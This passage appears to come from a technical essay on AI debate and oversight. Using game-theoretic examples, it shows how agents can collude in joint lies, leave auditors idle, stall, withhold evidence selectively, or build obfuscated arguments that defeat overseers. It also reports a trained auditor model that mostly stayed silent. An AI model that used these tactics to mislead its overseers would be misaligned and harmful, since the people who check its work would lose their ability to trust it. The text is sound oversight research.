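When q is one half, 2q − 1 is zero and no value of a makes truth dominant. If a is positive, joint truth-telling and joint lying are both equilibria. If a is negative, exactly one agent lies in each equilibrium without randomization. If a is zero, this is the same as the earlier coin-toss game, in which every pair of reports is an equilibrium. For any a, swapping the labels "truthful" and "false" leaves the table unchanged, so no reward for agreement can favour the truth. The overseer could still score the reports against each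 other, but that method has its own problems.

In this model, the agents always report the truth when the overseer's checks are even slightly better than chance, but the incentives reverse when q falls below one half. If q is 0.4 and agreement scores zero, lying is strictly dominant by 0.2 points. The overseer's checks alone would have been right 40% of the time, but the agents agree on the wrong answer every time, so the overseer never sees a dispute that might reveal how bad its checks are.

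High average accuracy is therefore not enough. Suppose 80% of programs are sound, and the overseer's check is right 90% of the time on sound programs but only 40% of the time on faulty ones. The check is right 80% of the time overall. But with no reward for agreement, the agents report "no fault" about every program, whether it is sound or faulty, so their reports carry no information. The check has to be right more than half the time on each kind of question the agents can tell apart, including kinds where the overseer can take in only part of the evidence.

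### Auditing agreed answers

When the overseer pays 0.8 for agreement, joint lying survives because agreement prevents a check. The overseer can remove this protection by auditing a random share r of agreed answers. Suppose the audit always finds the truth, and each agent loses 1 point if the agreed answer is false. Two liars then average

0.8(1 − r) − r = 0.8 − 1.8r

A liar that switches to telling the truth still gets 0.6, so once r exceeds 1/9, joint lying is no longer an equilibrium and telling the truth becomes strictly dominant. If the penalty for a false agreement were 4 points instead of 1, r would only need to exceed 1/24.

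If the audit is right only 80% of the time, on both true and false answers, the required audit rate rises from 11% to about 14%. But this assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the lie. If the audit always overlooks a certain kind of lie, auditing more often won't catch it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies assuming that agents settle on the worst equilibrium available, but leaves noisy and partial verification as an open problem.

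### When several agents agree

Agreement has even more power in Sornwanee's sequential model, where the agents can all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd. If they all agree, there is no debate, and the overseer has to accept their answer.

The result depends on how the overseer weighs evidence. The overseer starts with some belief about the two possible answers, and each answer's score is the logarithm of its weight in that belief. Each piece of evidence for the false answer raises that answer's score by 1, and each piece for the true answer raises its score by 1 + λ. The overseer ignores the fact that agents choose evidence to support their own side. Sornwanee assumes that the absolute value of λ is less than 1/n, where n is the number of agents, so an advantage of one supporter always outweighs the difference in evidence quality. The agents must also care much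 more about having their own answer chosen than about whether the overseer is right.

The debate must be long enough to overcome the overseer's initial belief. If the overseer is initially 90% sure of one answer and λ is 0.1, the theorem requires at least 22 rounds. If λ is positive, a debate this long finds the truth whenever at least half the agents defend it, and never otherwise, so q is effectively 1 or 0 depending on which sides the agents choose. In equilibrium they all choose the same side, and the overseer can't tell whether three agents who agree are lying or telling the truth.

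Auditing only unanimous answers does not solve this. Suppose, as an extension of Sornwanee's model, that the overseer audits unanimous answers at rate r and takes 1 point from each agent if the answer is false. With three agents, the last to answer gets about (1 − r)/3 − r on average if it joins the other two in a lie. When r is above roughly one quarter, it does better to dissent and lose the debate. But the answers are then no longer unanimous, so the overseer does not audit them, and the two liars win two to one. If the overseer audits half of all verdicts, including those that follow a debate, all three agents tell the truth.

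### Who checks when nobody lies

These models assume that checking is free and that the overseer always does it. In practice, an overseer may pay another agent to check. Game theorists study this situation as the inspection game.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point from an undetected lie, loses 4 from a lie that a checker catches, and gets 0 for telling the truth. The checker loses 0.1 points on each audit, but an audit always reveals a lie if there is one, and the checker then earns a bounty of 1 point. If the agent never lies, the checker only loses points by auditing, so it stops. The agent then does better by lying, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and that in turn makes telling the truth more attractive.

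The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. The checker is willing to randomize only if the expected bounty equals the cost, which happens when 10% of reports are lies. The agent is willing to randomize only if the expected payoff from lying is zero. With an audit rate of y, that payoff is (1 − y) − 4y, so y must be 20%. Since 80% of the lies escape audit, 8% of all reports are undetected lies.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the general property that each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 therefore leaves the share of lies at 10% and halves the audit rate, so undetected lies rise from 8% to 9% of reports. Doubling the bounty cuts the share of lies to 5% and leaves the audit rate unchanged.

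Commitment gives the overseer a much better result than the mixed equilibrium. If it binds itself to audit 21% of reports, a lie earns an average of 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 points, so telling the truth is strictly best. The audits lower the overseer's payoff by 0.021 points per report, compared with 0.020 in the mixed equilibrium, and the lies disappear. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat this kind of leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it, as a natural part of the subject. The commitment is hard to keep, because the audits no longer find any lies and the overseer could gain by quietly dropping them.

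Commitment matters in the inspection game because the game is not zero-sum. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a contrasting case, in which a judge hears from an expert and from a quack who cannot tell what is true. Once the expert's strategy is fixed, the rest of the game is zero-sum, and the judge does as well in the truthful equilibrium as it could by committing to a mechanism.

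### Planting errors to keep a checker working

Changing how the overseer pays the checker does not solve the problem by itself. *It Takes Two* (2024) presents an impossibility theorem for blockchains, networks whose members check one another's computations. If honest work always passes and checking has a cost, no payment rule has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checker are both always honest. A checker that is sure the work is honest can report "success" without looking, receive the same payment and save the cost of checking.

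Designers of such networks have responded by adding deliberate errors. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, which occasionally forces a worker to submit a wrong answer and pays it for doing so, so that the checker has a reason to look even when nobody cheats. In the inspection example, a bounty of 1 would keep the checker working if more than 10% of reports contained planted lies. With a bounty of 10, just over 1% would be enough.

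*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) analyses the same idea for firms. A restaurant owner hires someone to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills, and sometimes secretly removes money. She pays the checker only for reporting a mismatch when she took money, or no mismatch when she did not. In a numerical example, an employer secretly tells a worker to shirk in one case out of ten. The monitor gets about $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting shirking. A monitor that looks earns $2 on average and one that guesses earns $1, so the difference just covers the $1 effort cost of looking. If the employer told the worker to shirk in only one case out of a hundred, the payment for correctly reporting shirking would have to be $100.

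The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor which cases are planted, as Rahman acknowledges. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) identifies another weakness: if only certain known participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may look only at their work. An overseer of coding agents could plant known bugs with fairly little effort, but they would need to resemble the bugs that agents produce, or a checker could learn to find the planted ones and ignore the rest.

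Some evidence suggests that occasional checks can discipline language models. In the experiments of *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a few random spot-checks preserved safety about as well as full audits. However, the paper attributes this mainly to having claims that the checker can partly verify, and it finds no sharp audit threshold like the 20% in the inspection example. The calculated threshold is therefore a poor guide to the exact audit rate at which real models would stop lying.

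### A solver and an auditor in training

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two AI models that learn together. A solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for checking. The solver gets a built-in gain, Ω, from a misaligned answer. This represents habits left by ordinary training, such as giving a plausible guess instead of admitting uncertainty. In the basic model, the only equilibrium is

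share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Here r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, r_audit is the penalty for each audit, and r_fp is an extra penalty for auditing a good answer. The solver receives r_A if its answer passes an audit or isn't audited, and r_M if it fails one. In the earlier example, r_catch is 1, r_audit is 0.1, r_fp is 0 and the solver's gain Ω is 1. The difference between r_A and r_M is 5, because a caught solver keeps its gain of 1 and still ends up with −4. With these values, the formulas again give bad answers 10% of the time and audits 20% of the time.

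An overseer might add a penalty of 0.2 for each needless audit to discourage false alarms. This would lower the share of aligned answers from 90% to 75%, because auditing would become worthwhile only when there are more bad answers to catch.

Agarwal and colleagues also allow the verdict to be wrong. Audits deter the solver through the difference between a bad answer's chance of failing an audit and a good answer's chance of failing one. If these are 80% and 20%, the difference is 0.6, the same 2q − 1 as in the report-and-check model. With the stakes above, the committed audit rate needed to deter lying rises from 20% to one third. If the verdict is right only 60% of the time, the difference is 0.2, and even auditing every answer leaves the solver indifferent between lying and telling the truth. When lying brings a gain of its own, a check that is right more than half the time is therefore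 not always enough to deter it.

A larger penalty can compensate for a weaker check, but it also falls on honest solvers. At an audit rate of one third, an honest solver fails an audit on one answer in fifteen and loses 5 points each time, an average of 0.33 per answer. If honest answers earned 0 points before penalties and declining to answer also earned 0, the solver would decline.

Noisy verdicts can also keep the auditor working by rewarding it when good answers fail. If the auditor earns 1 point for every failed answer and a fifth of good answers fail, it averages 0.2 points per audit even when the solver is always honest. That is more than the 0.1 points it gives up to run each audit, so it audits everything and the solver's best reply is honesty. This is an equilibrium without randomization, but it requires the overseer to support an audit of every answer, and the overseer rejects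 a fifth of the good ones.

To keep the auditor from staying silent, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random draw takes place after the auditor has decided and stays hidden from both agents, and both can lose points for an error found this way. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time and reviews 10% of unflagged answers. If the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, the judge reviews 64% of the bad and 19% of the good, which is enough to make lying unprofitable with the stakes above. If the auditor flags nothing, the judge reviews 10% of each, and the solver still gains 0.7 points on average by lying. Random review exposes some errors whatever the auditor does, but deterring lies may still depend on the auditor flagging bad answers.

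In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, two copies of a seven-billion-parameter coding model played a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time at a checkpoint midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection problem, in which the auditor has too little reason to look for bugs once correct programs become common.

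That explanation may be incomplete. At the end of that run, about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out tasks were still wrong programs, so the auditor still had many errors to find. It lost no points for staying silent about a wrong program, but it lost 2 points for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm. An auditor that found it hard to write valid tests could have stopped just to avoid these penalties.

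Agarwal and colleagues also tried changing the rewards during training. After each round, a controller chose among eight reward tables based on the pair's recent performance. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of the solver's responses, counting refusals to attempt a task as responses, while the rate stayed near 60% under three methods with fixed rewards. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining tasks. When it had to attempt the held-out tasks it would have declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it tended to decline tasks it was more likely to fail. On a separate set of programming problems, it gave fewer wrong answers than the model trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had one main training run, so the comparison is only suggestive.

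### Zero-sum scoring and its alternatives

In the report-and-check model, truth beats a lie by at least 2q − 1 − |a| points, whatever the opponent does. This margin is largest when a is zero, which makes the game zero-sum, so zero-sum scoring requires the least accuracy from the overseer. The overseer must still check the reports, however. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that competitive debate can settle into a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the arguments carry no information and the overseer does no better than it would without them. Its model treats the debate as cheap talk, in which the agents can say anything without penalty.

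Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* abandons zero-sum scoring for a different reason. The overseer in this debate judges each statement as it is made, and the debate may end after any statement. Suppose the chance of ending is 10% each time, and a convincing rebuttal moves one point from the opponent to the speaker. A false rebuttal would then gain 1 point and lose it again only if the debate continued. Even against an opponent that always exposed it, the false rebuttal would average 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points. That is better than conceding, so a beaten agent would keep arguing in the hope that the debate ended before its opponent could reply.

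Demski therefore kept the gain at 1 point but raised the loss to 2. The same false rebuttal now scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average, so the agent does better by conceding. An agent that has already lied also has no reason to keep defending the lie, because points accumulate and its earlier loss stays the same whatever it does next.

Kovařík had already warned against such changes in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). He imagined an agent that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the agent's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% risk of confusing the overseer. Suppose the agent would win half the time if it didn't mention the flaw, and 55% of the time if it did and the overseer wasn't confused. With 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, mentioning the flaw gains the agent 0.09 points on average if confusion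 counts as a draw. If confusion counts as a loss for both agents, the agent loses 0.01 points on average by mentioning the flaw, so it keeps quiet.

Kovařík's broader concern was that unless rewards are fully adversarial, the agents' combined score can change, which gives them a reason not to attack each other. Under Demski's scoring, each convincing rebuttal lowers the combined score by 1 point. If each agent rebuts the other once, both end up with −1, and if neither does, both get 0. Demski acknowledged that if agents can always find a convincing false rebuttal, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains from its own attack but both do badly when they attack each other.

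When neither agent challenges the other, the overseer cannot tell honest agreement from a truce, because two honest agents would concede at once too. Silence also leaves the agents with little practice at the rebuttals that are supposed to deter lies.

The report-and-check model suggests that Kovařík's insistence on fully adversarial rewards is somewhat too strict. Small departures from zero-sum scoring can be safe, but how small they must be depends on how reliable the overseer's checks are. If the checks are right 80% of the time, truthful reporting stays strictly dominant for any agreement reward below 0.6. A reward of 0.02 is enough to remove that guarantee if the checks are right only 51% of the time.

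### When every honest claim has a convincing rebuttal

In the comments on Demski's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a problem that also affects zero-sum scoring. Suppose every honest statement has a dishonest rebuttal that convinces the overseer, just as every dishonest statement has an honest one. Shah argued that, in the worst case, no rule that scores agents by the overseer's judgements can then make honesty the only equilibrium.

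This is because the agents' scores depend on which statements convince the overseer. If every statement has a convincing reply, the scores give no way to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Suppose both agents are honest in some equilibrium. Replacing each honest statement with a dishonest one that affects the overseer in the same way leaves every payoff unchanged, so the dishonest strategies also form an equilibrium. The report-and-check model with q at one half is a small example, since swapping truth and falsehood leaves its table unchanged for every value of a.

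The symmetry is exact only if honest and dishonest statements are also equally easy to find and equally likely to convince. Those conditions may not hold even if every true claim has a false reply. Where the symmetry does hold, Shah expected one of two outcomes. Either the first agent says something and the second concedes, or the agents rebut each other indefinitely and any winner is the one that speaks last.

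Demski's scoring makes it easier for a lie to go unchallenged in this case. If the first agent opens with a lie, an honest second agent gains 1 point by exposing it, but there is then a 90% chance that the debate continues and the second agent loses 2 points to a false reply. Exposing the lie averages −0.8 points, so the honest agent concedes, because the penalty meant to discourage false rebuttals also applies to true ones.

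Shah's conclusion changes if some honest statements have no convincing reply. If the debate lasts long enough to reach one, the honest agent gets the last word, and honesty is the only equilibrium even under zero-sum scoring. In the dispute over primes below 16, that statement is "15 is 3 times 5." The overseer can check it, and no argument about the rest of the count can overturn it. A reviewer of a debate protocol should therefore look for such statements in the kinds of dispute the protocol will be used to settle.

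Demski conceded Shah's point about the worst case. In his edit to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he adopted the weaker assumption that convincing dishonest replies might always exist but be harder to find during training. This would break the symmetry, because agents with limited ability would find honest rebuttals more often.

The scoring determines how much harder it must be to answer a true rebuttal convincingly than a false one. Suppose the debate always continues long enough for a reply, and agents can convincingly answer 80% of false rebuttals and 30% of true ones. Under Demski's rule, a false rebuttal then averages −0.6 and a true one 0.4, so honesty is the better strategy. If more capable agents can answer 60% of true rebuttals, a true rebuttal averages −0.2 and honest critics do better to stay silent. Critics lose the incentive to expose lies once the chance of a convincing false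 answer exceeds one half. Demski supposed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a convincing reply to any claim, so an honest equilibrium that depends on true rebuttals being harder to answer could disappear as the agents improve.

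## When the overseer can take in only part of the evidence

An overseer whose checks are always right can still reach a wrong answer if it has time for only a few of them. The agents can then try to win without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention. Kovařík and Carey study this problem with a model they call feature debate, in which agents never make false statements. In some of these debates, the only equilibrium answer is wrong.

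### How feature debate works

The model represents the world as a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. For a program, a feature could be 1 if a certain function handles empty input and 0 if it fails. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as the probability that the program is faulty.

Both agents know every feature. They announce their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time. A coin toss decides who speaks first, and the agents then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The overseer hears 2N features and forms a final belief b, which is the average value of the quantity given what it has heard. It assigns zero-sum rewards that favour the agent whose answer is nearer to b:

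first agent's payoff = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

The overseer knows in advance how likely each state of the world is, and it updates correctly by Bayes' rule, except that it treats the revealed features as if they had come up by chance. It ignores that each agent picked the features that helped its case.

### An interval of equilibrium answers

Suppose two functions in a program may each reverse the sign of a number, and the question is whether the final output has the wrong sign. It does if exactly one function reverses the sign, since two reversals cancel out. The overseer thinks each function has a 1% chance of reversing the sign. In fact both do, so the output has the right sign and the true answer is 0. Each agent can reveal one feature, and the program has plenty of features irrelevant to the question.

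The overseer starts with a belief of about 0.02. If it hears of one reversal, its belief rises to 0.99, and if it hears of both, it falls to 0. The second speaker therefore controls the outcome. If it wants a high belief, it makes sure the overseer hears of exactly one reversal. If it wants a low belief, it reveals the other reversal if its opponent has mentioned one, and otherwise talks about something irrelevant. When both agents play optimally, the final belief is 0.99 if the agent with the higher answer speaks second and 0.02 if the agent with the lower answer does.

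Kovařík and Carey prove that two beliefs of this kind are always the ends of an interval, and that the optimal answers are exactly those inside it. When both answers lie in the interval, the second speaker wins by the distance between them. Each agent speaks second half the time, so these wins cancel out on average. An agent whose answer is outside the interval loses on average to one whose answer is inside.

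Here the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.99. The agents are in equilibrium if both answer 0.99 or both answer 0.5, even though the truth is 0. The debate is therefore far from truth promoting in this world. If the overseer's probabilities are right, such a world comes up only once in 10,000 times. But if reversals are common and the overseer wrongly thinks they are rare, such worlds will come up often.

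### How many arguments are enough

Letting each agent reveal two features solves the problem, because an agent that benefits from the truth can then reveal both reversals, whatever its opponent does. Kovařík and Carey's general condition follows from the same reasoning. If each agent can reveal N features and the question depends on at most N, either agent can reveal all the relevant ones, so the true answer is the only optimal one. This holds however the overseer interprets selective disclosure, because no relevant feature has to stay hidden.

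Kovařík and Carey show that the guarantee can fail when a question depends on N + 1 features instead of N. The error in the worst world can then be 1, the largest possible. For some questions of a different kind, the error averages one half over all worlds.

The first kind takes more arguments to prove than to refute. Suppose the question is whether all ten modules of a program are sound, and the overseer initially gives each module a 50% chance of being sound. If all ten are sound, the agent defending "yes" has to reveal every one of them, while its opponent can talk about irrelevant features. If each agent can make ten arguments, the overseer reaches the truth. With nine arguments each, the overseer's belief that all ten are sound stops at 1/2, and with seven it stops at 1/8. If one module is faulty, however, the agent defending "no" needs only one argument.

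The damage depends on what the overseer assumes about the modules it has not heard about. If it initially thinks each module is 99% likely to be sound, seven arguments bring its belief to 97%. Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 by taking the opposite extreme. In their example, every feature can take any value between 0 and 1, and the claim is that N + 1 of them equal 1. The overseer gives this a probability of zero until it has heard the last of those features. Worlds where the claim is true almost never occur, so the result is more troubling for worst-case guarantees than for ordinary debates.

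### A unique answer that tells the overseer nothing

The average error can be one half even when no rare world is involved. Suppose each of the two sign-reversing functions from the earlier example has a 50% chance of reversing the sign, and each agent can again make only one argument. The overseer's belief starts at 1/2 and stays there if the overseer learns about only one function. Together the agents could reveal both, but the agent that would lose if they did talks about something irrelevant instead.

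The final belief is therefore 1/2 whichever agent speaks second, and the interval of optimal answers shrinks to that single point. Answering 1/2 is strictly dominant if both agents argue as well as they can, and the only equilibrium is for both to answer 1/2. An agent that gives the true answer against an opponent that answers 1/2 gets a payoff of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The true answer is always 0 or 1, so the equilibrium answer is always wrong by 1/2 and gives the overseer no information.

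This example works only if the agents have something irrelevant to say. If the program had only these two features and each argument had to reveal a new one, the overseer would learn both. Banning irrelevant arguments would therefore help if the overseer could recognise them. Without such a ban, an answer of 1/2 does little harm if the overseer reads it as "undecided".

### Stalling

Some questions let an agent make its opponent use up arguments. Kovařík and Carey construct one by adding an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to an ordinary question. If the problem is present and the fix is not, the answer becomes 0. At first, this possibility hardly affects the overseer's belief, because the problem is so unlikely. Once an agent reveals the problem, the belief drops to 0, and the opponent has to use an argument to reveal the fix.

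The exchange becomes more lopsided when it takes several arguments to answer one. Suppose a reviewer can point to four alarming but harmless settings in a program, and the coder needs three arguments per setting to show that it is harmless. The reviewer uses four arguments, and the coder needs twelve before it can say anything about the original question. If each side gets ten arguments, the reviewer wins even though the program is sound. A reviewer that speaks last can also win with just one such setting by raising it in its final turn, unless the coder has already explained why it is harmless.

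### When a unique answer is false

Debate has a unique equilibrium answer for a large class of questions in which each feature is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose several tools have tested a program for a memory fault, and the question is how likely the program is to have one. If the tools' errors are unrelated, each result shifts the overseer's belief by an amount that does not depend on the other results.

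Log-odds make this easy to calculate. A claim's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 0 means even odds, positive numbers favour the claim and negative numbers count against it. To apply Bayes' rule, the overseer adds the strength of each piece of evidence to its initial log-odds.

The agent arguing for the claim does best to reveal the N strongest items for it, and its opponent does best to reveal the N strongest against it. If an agent runs out of helpful items, it reveals irrelevant ones. The final belief is then the same whoever speaks first. Kovařík and Carey conclude that the interval is a single point and that both agents give that answer in the only Nash equilibrium.

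A small example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows that this answer can be badly wrong. The overseer starts at even odds. One tool reports a fault with a strength of +2, and a weaker tool agrees with a strength of +1. Three other tools find no fault, each with a strength of −1.5. All the evidence adds up to −1.5, which gives a 0.18 probability of a fault. In the model, this is the true answer because no one could do better with the evidence that exists.

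| Arguments per agent (N) | Evidence for a fault | Evidence against | Total log-odds | Equilibrium answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +3 | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

With one argument each, the agents reveal the strongest piece of evidence on each side, and the overseer puts the probability of a fault at 0.62. An agent that answered 0.18 against an opponent's 0.62 would lose 0.44 points. Every statement in the debate is true, the game is zero-sum, the overseer's arithmetic is correct and the equilibrium answer is unique, yet the overseer wrongly concludes that a fault is more likely than not. A wrong answer of 0.62 does not look like a failure, whereas an answer of 1/2 would.

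When each agent can make two arguments, the fault side has used all its evidence and its opponent has one item left, so the answer is 0.50. When each can make three, the overseer hears everything relevant and the answer is correct. The question depends on five features, so three arguments per agent can be enough even though Kovařík and Carey's condition requires five.

In log-odds, the error is the unheard evidence against the claim minus the unheard evidence for it, which is 3 − 1 = 2 when N is 1 and 1.5 when N is 2. Short debates of this kind therefore favour a side with a few strong items over a side with many moderate ones. Lengthening a debate can also make its answer less accurate. Suppose two items of +2 support a claim and items of −2, −1 and −1 count against it. The full evidence gives a probability of 0.50, and so does a debate with one argument per side. With two arguments per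 side, the answer rises to 0.73, and with three it returns to 0.50.

The overseer can sometimes tell how far off its answer might be. If each agent reveals its strongest items, no unheard item is stronger than the weakest one revealed for the same side. Kovařík and Carey show that an overseer that also knows how many features matter can then calculate a bound on its error. In the tool example, suppose the overseer knows there are five results. When N is 2, one result is missing, and their bound puts the true answer between 0.18 and 0.82. When N is 1, three are missing and the bound runs from below 0.01 to above 0.99, so an overseer that calculates it knows not to act on the 0.62.

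A debate can also safely end early if the overseer knows that later features matter much less than earlier ones. Kovařík and Carey consider questions in which the first feature accounts for up to half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for up to a quarter, and so on. Each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. After 100 arguments from each agent, the error is less than a thousandth of the maximum variation. In practice, the hard part is knowing in advance which features matter most.

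### Testing a debate by swapping the speaking order

An overseer usually cannot compute the interval of optimal answers, but a designer can look for signs that it is wide. Suppose the designer assigns the answers 0.02 and 0.99 to the agents in the first sign-reversal example. The agent defending 0.99 gains 0.97 points if it speaks second and loses 0.97 if it speaks first. Since both answers are optimal, the interval is at least 0.97 wide. At least one end of any interval is half its width or more from the truth, so some equilibrium answer is wrong by at least 0.485.

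Kovařík and Carey therefore propose testing whether reversing the speaking order substantially changes the agents' payoffs. If it does, the debate is probably far from truth promoting. Randomising the order makes the debate fair to the agents but does not narrow the interval.

The agents must defend different answers during the test. If both say 0.99, each gets 0 in either order, so the test shows no order effect. A large order effect is a reason to distrust a debate, but debates with a small one can also fail. In the tool example with one argument each, the overseer ends at 0.62 whoever speaks first, and in the parity example it ends at 1/2.

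Experiments have found such effects with AI judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated in pairs, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. The questions were matters of opinion, so the results don't show whether this advantage can lead a judge to a false answer. Human judges can also give the last speaker an advantage. In 8% of the debates that human judges decided wrongly in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge ended the debate immediately after changing their mind, which left no chance for a rebuttal.

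A judge's own bias can also produce an order effect, even when neither agent has the last word. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both agents write each round's arguments simultaneously, then showed judges the same text in both orders. A small Llama model was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, showed no significant effect. The smaller models favoured the first argument in this format, the opposite of the bias in the 2025 experiment.

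Human judges may have a similar bias, though the evidence is weaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. The participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The difference may have arisen because the two stories in which the correct side spoke first were easier.

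A designer can separate these causes with two tests. In the first, the judge sees the same simultaneous arguments in both orders, so any difference in the verdict comes from the judge. In the second, the agents hold new debates, speaking in turn with the order reversed, so they can also change what they say. If only the second test shows a large effect, the likely cause is the advantage of speaking last, and longer debates or a guaranteed right of reply may help. If the first test shows one too, the designer needs to correct the judge's bias or find a better judge.

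### What the model leaves out

Kovařík and Carey justify leaving lies out of their model by arguing that an agent has no reason to lie if its opponent can point out the lie and the overseer can then check and punish it. This reasoning does not cover the final argument, which gets no reply. A real protocol would need to allow a last challenge or save a check for that argument. The model also assumes that both agents know everything and argue perfectly. In practice, a more skilful agent might win while arguing the weaker side, and a losing agent might complicate the debate in the hope of a lucky result.

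The overseer's naivety is another simplification. In the 50% version of the sign-reversal question, an agent that talks about something irrelevant after its opponent has revealed one function is probably hiding the other. An overseer aware of the agents' motives could infer this. It could also choose rules that make the agents' choice of evidence informative. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows that an overseer able to check only a few examples can often identify the side that has many more of them. The overseer announces a random ranking of the possible examples and favours the agent that presents the higher-ranked one, because the side with more examples is more likely to have it.

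The largest omission is that agents can reveal individual features but cannot make claims about many at once. With such claims, the question about ten modules becomes easy. The agent defending "yes" claims that all ten are sound, its opponent has to name a faulty one, and the overseer checks that module. Kovařík and Carey expected such claims to be critical to the success of debate.

The difference is large for parity questions. Suppose the answer depends on 1,024 functions, each of which may reverse a sign. In feature debate, an agent may need 1,024 arguments to establish the answer. In cross-examination, the step-checking method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first agent instead writes out a 1,023-step calculation that combines the functions two at a time. The overseer reads ten bits to learn which step the second agent disputes and three more, the step's two inputs and its result,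 to check it. These thirteen bits are enough only if the second agent can find the wrong step.

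## When the debaters themselves cannot find the flaw

Both debaters can know that an argument is wrong even when neither can say where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly tell that she is wrong. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a stronger version of the same check, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

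To defend her claim, Alice divides the range from 2 to the number's square root, where the smaller of the two primes must lie, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. She chooses the intervals so that, as far as either debater can tell, each is equally likely to contain the factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he had a quick way to tell, he could use it repeatedly to find the factor. He has to guess, and nine times out of ten he disputes a true claim. Even if he guesses right, Alice splits that interval into ten more. For a number with several hundred digits, Bob would have to guess right in hundreds of rounds, so he almost certainly loses.

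In the earlier debate about the primes below 16, Bob won because he could count them himself and always knew which half was wrong. Here he knows only that a flaw exists. Researchers call Alice's case an obfuscated argument, which means both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can feasibly find it. This problem does not arise in Irving and colleagues' proof for the 2018 protocol, because debaters with unlimited computing power can always find the factor.

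### Factoring in 2026

The example works only if factoring is hard, and no one has proved that it is. RSA encryption relies on the same assumption, so many people have tried to refute it, lately with the help of AI. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a 270-digit (896-bit) number. Ordinary computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. AI agents at Google DeepMind also found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

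In November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA altogether. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the rumours were false. The actual discovery was a quantum algorithm for attacking lattice-based encryption, a newer kind. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, called it a huge development but no imminent danger to current encryption. A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 with an algorithm known since the 1990s, but no one has built such a computer.

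Factoring is nevertheless an odd problem to rely on. If the question is whether a number has a factor below some limit, such a factor proves a "yes" and the complete list of prime factors proves a "no", and both are easy to check. Problems whose "yes" and "no" answers are both easy to check tend to be easy to solve. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, knows of only three exceptions, one of which is factoring. A fast factoring method would therefore be less surprising than a fast method for many other hard problems. It would invalidate this example, but obfuscated arguments also occur in debates unrelated to factoring.

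### Obfuscation in human debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described this problem after testing debate with people on physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not settle the question alone. Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play could be too hard to compute. The new finding was that a dishonest debater could often deliberately make an argument, in ordinary language, whose flaw neither debater could find.

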